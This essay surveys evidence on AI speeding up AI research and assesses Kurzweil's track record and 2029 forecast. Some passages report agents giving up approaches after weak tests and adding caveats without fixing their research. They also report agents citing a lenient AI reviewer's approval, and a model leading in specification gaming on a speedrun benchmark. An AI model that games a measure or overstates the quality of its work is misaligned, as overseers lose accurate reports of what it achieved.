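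The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, and gave them up after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

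Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one of the questions with different software, showed nearly all the same failures. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported a similar result on 25 research challenges. Agents had 12 hours, powerful chips and freedom to design their own experiments and measures of success, but all five models fell below the target.

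Agents do much better when the goal is to improve a number. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs of this kind of test by 18 models, with some runs lasting eight days. Its developers doubt that methods that succeed in these tests would necessarily help with real models.

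The kind of improvement seems to be changing too. In a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Fable introduced new ideas and set the record, and that it also led in specification gaming, another name for reward hacking.

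### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

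Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the pace had risen by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models reduced the central estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic had most of the key evidence removed from the public report.

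These results are compatible with the failed research papers, because people at Anthropic can choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed, while AI does the engineering and improves whatever they can measure. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies requires open-ended research. If only a small part does, agents that are bad at such research could still speed up progress a lot.

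A faster pace is not yet an explosion. By Cunningham and colleagues' definition, acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with the number of people and chips held constant. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the faster pace, but the amount of computation was still growing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He suggests that, on a simple extrapolation, AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year, long before Kurzweil's 2045. The warning is reasonable, but one doubling of the pace doesn't show whether the next will take less time or more, which is what r measures.

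### Better at what?

Good's machine by definition surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so he didn't need to say how anyone would recognise an improvement. An actual self-improving system has to compare each new version with the old one and keep the better one, and the test it uses is at best a proxy for intelligence.

Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit, the computation a developer saves, but somebody first has to choose the performance that the computation is supposed to achieve. One common choice is how well OpenAI's GPT-2 predicted text in 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach that level about 700-fold by 2026. A system that improved itself by this measure would need less computation to predict text equally well, but it would not necessarily become a better scientist.

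Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back into research for progress to accelerate. AI could get better at optimising code while its judgment, or its ability to learn an unfamiliar job, improved slowly. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow acceleration could still spread, for example if a system optimising its benchmark scores found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

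To make a machine better at research in general, developers would need a test of good research. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had several AI reviewers, which identified many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but since both papers were bad, this doesn't show whether it would have accepted a good one. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. A self-improving system that used that tool as its test would have counted two rejected papers as successes.

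## How Kurzweil's predictions have fared, and what that shows

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990, so people can test his method without waiting for 2029. Most tests focus on *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, his 1999 book, which describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He rated 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 as correct, while independent volunteers put the figure at 42 percent or lower.

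### One book, several scores

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. He counted the 12 as essentially correct because he expected them to come true within a few years and the book had made its predictions by decade.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided the same predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated statements in random order as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. One volunteer rated all 172 and the others rated at least ten each, for a total of 531 ratings. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

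*Assessing Kurzweil* also reports results from a second panel, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia. That panel rated the predictions more harshly, but its ratings are less reliable because nobody randomised the order. In 2020, 34 people answered a call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, and made 3,078 ratings of the book's predictions for 2019.

| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
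|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partially correct |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Kurzweil's figure is normal for someone grading himself. In *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, another futurist rates 66 percent of his own forecasts correct and 22 percent essentially correct, a total of 88 percent.

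The score also depends on how the grader divides the text. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil had earlier counted only 108 predictions in the book and judged 102 (94 percent) correct or essentially correct. The book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Someone who treated it as a single prediction would probably have marked it false. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, the parts will score 70 percent on average, but the whole prediction will be right only about 34 percent of the time.

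Some grades depend on how a single word is read, such as "computers" in Kurzweil's prediction that most portable computers would not have keyboards. He called the prediction correct because most music players, cameras, phones and tablets had none. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* replied that notebooks did have keyboards and still outsold tablets, and that smartphones shouldn't count because people didn't use them in place of notebooks. I think Kurzweil has the better case, since the full prediction describes devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions.

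He judged some other predictions more leniently. He argued that one about displays that project images directly onto the eye required only that such displays exist.

Armstrong and colleagues told their volunteers to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to someone making plans in 1999, not whether it looked impressive ten years later. That makes their 42 percent figure a better guide to how far to rely on the next forecast. They still thought the figure was impressive, because many of the predictions were specific. It's hard to say how impressive, since nobody asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things. The predictions also depend on one another. If computers had stopped getting faster, dozens would have failed together, so the 172 predictions amount to far fewer than 172 separate tests.

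Other people have made the 86 percent figure sound broader than it is. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, quoted in Luu's *Futurist predictions*, describes the 147 predictions as those Kurzweil "has made since the 1990's", but they all come from one book and are for a single year.

### Which kinds of prediction came true

Kurzweil's hardware predictions were good for 2009 but poor for 2019. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and a $300 graphics card could already do that in 2008. For 2019, he expected a machine costing about $6,000 in that year's money to perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critic's blog post, compares that prediction with an Apple iMac Pro, which cost more than $10,000 and performed about 1.1 × 10¹³, less than a thousandth of the predicted figure. AI chips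 are a fairer comparison, but even in early 2023, $6,000 worth of average AI chips performed only about a fiftieth of what he had predicted for 2019. Together, his two predictions required calculations per dollar to double almost twelve times in ten years, while doubling every 18 months would have produced fewer than seven doublings.

Kurzweil did better on narrow software abilities. He correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. He also expected telephones that translate speech by 2009, and the first apps for this appeared that year. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, while his software predictions were generally much better. Speech recognition, automatic captions and machine translation had become good enough only in the previous few years, and the commenter doubted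 that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 from the methods of the time.

Predictions about how people would live and work were much less reliable. All the volunteers who rated them agreed that five of the predictions for 2019 were false, all about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance, including a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The book also predicted that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion by 2009, but the United States was in a deep recession that year. The New Atlantis cited this example from Alex Knapp's assessment in Forbes, which found most of the 2009 predictions wrong.

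Economic growth didn't take off later either. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, between 2002 and 2024 the US economy grew by more than 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle".

In nanotechnology, he expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a common form of computer circuit by 2019, but computers still use silicon. His predictions about the brain are harder to grade. He predicted that by 2019 people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, but scientists already knew this in 1999. More volunteers chose "cannot decide" for this prediction than for any other.

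Predictions with a measurable criterion were easier to grade, but they don't seem to have been more accurate. Kurzweil was right about the chess match and the trillion calculations, but wrong about the 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations and the nanotubes. His two highest-rated predictions for 2019 were that there would still be a human underclass and that privacy would still be a political issue despite strong encryption. In both cases he predicted that an existing problem would continue, which is usually safer than predicting a number. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that some predictions failed because they were so specific.

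Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he is right about what will happen but too early. If he is ten years early, most of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2019 should come true by 2029, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expected. But the same corrections would move his 1999 forecast of human-level AI from 2029 to 2039 or 2059. His general record is therefore a poor reason to trust the 2029 date, and recent progress in AI provides better ones.

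### The 2029 forecast today

Kurzweil's date is no longer much earlier than most experts'. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He has suggested a hard test for AGI, which is to see if a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

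His co-founder Shane Legg is more optimistic. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent. He defines this as a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which is much less than the expertise in thousands of fields that Kurzweil now requires.

Legg's forecast is not independent of Kurzweil's. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he traced his view to reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001. The book convinced him that computation and data would grow exponentially for decades, and he concluded that methods that could use more of both would become increasingly valuable.

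A few years ago, a wider group of researchers forecast later dates. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the date was 2060. Most of the progress in reasoning and long tasks came after the 2023 survey, so it is better evidence of how quickly expert opinion can change than of what experts think now.

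Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that he did not share Kurzweil's technological optimism, but he has since changed his mind. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes him as saying that the Singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still has to unload the dishwasher. Aaronson concluded that, twenty years earlier, he would have seen the past few weeks of AI news as the start of a Singularity.

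Several company leaders agree. Kahn reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered the Singularity on January 1. The number of companies formed through their service had more than doubled. Academics quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagree, because AI can't yet learn as it works or make itself smarter. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, adds that nobody knows what the word means. None of these people claims that the merger Kurzweil predicts for 2045 has begun.

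### Quiggin's knife-edge

John Quiggin is sceptical for economic reasons. *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is mostly a reprint of his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. The book had taken six weeks to reach him in Australia, about as long as one would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. He used this to argue that progress had been very fast in computing and slow almost everywhere else.

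In the original *Singularity draft review* (2005), Quiggin asked what happens to the economy when computing becomes a thousand times cheaper. He thought this depended on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more computing people buy as its price falls. If the elasticity is ε and the price falls by a factor of m, people buy m^ε times as much computing and spend m^(ε − 1) times as much on it.

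| Elasticity | Computing bought after a thousandfold price cut | Spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 250 times as much | falls to a quarter |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | stays the same |
| 1.2 | about 4,000 times as much | grows fourfold |

If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before, but if it is above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, which grows faster and faster. Steady growth requires a value very close to 1, a condition Quiggin calls a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the value was slightly above 1, and he would not rule out very rapid growth.

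Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applies this to the current AI boom. Superintelligent agents, if they arrive, could take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave many others largely unaffected, in which case most of the money now going into data centres will be lost. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but says no one can be sure.

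Spending on AI chips rose sharply in 2025 even though computation became much cheaper, but this does not establish that the elasticity of demand is well above 1. Companies bought those chips because they expected future revenue, and Quiggin is asking whether customers will provide it. His argument is a good reason not to infer an economic transformation from cheap computing. It is a weaker argument about Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, because low demand for computing would not show what the best machines can do.

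### Kurzweil's latest statements

*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu, September 2026) reported that Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029 and a millionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045.

That month he also became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to connect brains to computers without surgery. People would inhale tiny charged particles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense has tested parts of the technology on mice, and the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Its rival Neuralink has put implants into about a dozen people, some of whom can control a computer by thought. Kurzweil's forecast of brain-to-cloud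 connections in the 2030s therefore leaves very little time to get from mice and a few patients to the general public.

Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that Kurzweil also expects that by 2032 science will be adding at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Scientists are far from convinced. Even an effective treatment would take years to confirm, because doctors would have to wait to see whether people lived longer.

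### What a correct date would prove

If nearly everyone agrees in 2029 that AI has reached the human level, Kurzweil would deserve a lot of credit, especially compared with critics who thought this unlikely even by 2045. But a prediction can come true for a reason its author never considered. For instance, Kurzweil predicted that most meetings would be remote by 2019. They weren't, but in 2020 a pandemic sent many people's meetings online. If he had chosen 2020, he would have had the right date, but because of the pandemic rather than the technology he expected.

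Kurzweil's 2029 prediction relied on two main developments. According to the website Fourmilab's review of his 2005 book, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a brain around 2020, and reverse-engineering the brain to then produce human-level machines around 2030. Hardware that cheap is many years behind his schedule, so companies spent billions of dollars instead, and the software came mainly from training neural networks rather than from reverse-engineering the brain. If his date still proves correct, it will be because these errors roughly cancelled out.

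Other arguments lead to the same date. Vinge, for instance, expected superhuman intelligence by 2030, though he thought software would lag behind hardware. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and soon surpasses people, Vinge will be right too, so the date alone can't show whose reasoning was better.

A correct final date need not outweigh mistakes about the intermediate stages, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we start out 50 percent confident that Kurzweil's argument is sound. If the chance of a correct date is 60 percent when the argument is sound and 20 percent when it isn't, a correct date raises our confidence to 75 percent. But if the chance of missing both intermediate stages is 20 percent when the argument is sound and 80 percent when it isn't, those misses lower our confidence to 43 percent.

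Kurzweil's best defence is that the law of accelerating returns never depended on a particular technical route. In his 2010 essay he says nobody can predict which project, company or technical standard will succeed, but the price and capacity of information technology are still predictable, just as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. Kurzweil had also expected neural networks to take up much of the world's computing by 2019, although he thought their designs would come partly from the brain.

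This defence works well for the price of computing. Armstrong and colleagues tested the law by imagining different histories. They could easily think of events that would have changed the pace of evolution or of technology in general, such as more meteor impacts or a second, deadlier Black Death, so they concluded that the broad version of the law was almost certainly wrong. But they could think of few ways for a technological civilisation to have lasted through the past fifty years without exponential progress in computing. If one kind of chip had failed, engineers would probably have improved another.

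The route to machine intelligence matters because it determines how much computation is needed and what else has to happen first. Copying a brain requires better scans, while training a network depends on data and budgets. The law of accelerating returns is compatible with either route, and also with nobody finding the software until 2060, so it can't explain why human-level AI should arrive in 2029. Kurzweil got that date by adding assumptions about the route, specifically about the brain and its software.

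Legg's version of the argument is better, because cheap computing makes it more likely that somebody will find a method that works. But it gives no date for this, and it relies on a general belief about how technology develops. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that debates about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements of this kind, and less about the technology itself. Kurzweil's own record contains evidence on both sides. Cheaper computing helped researchers find a way to make machines recognise and translate speech. But computing also kept getting cheaper between 2009 and 2019 without anyone producing the convincing virtual touch he had predicted.
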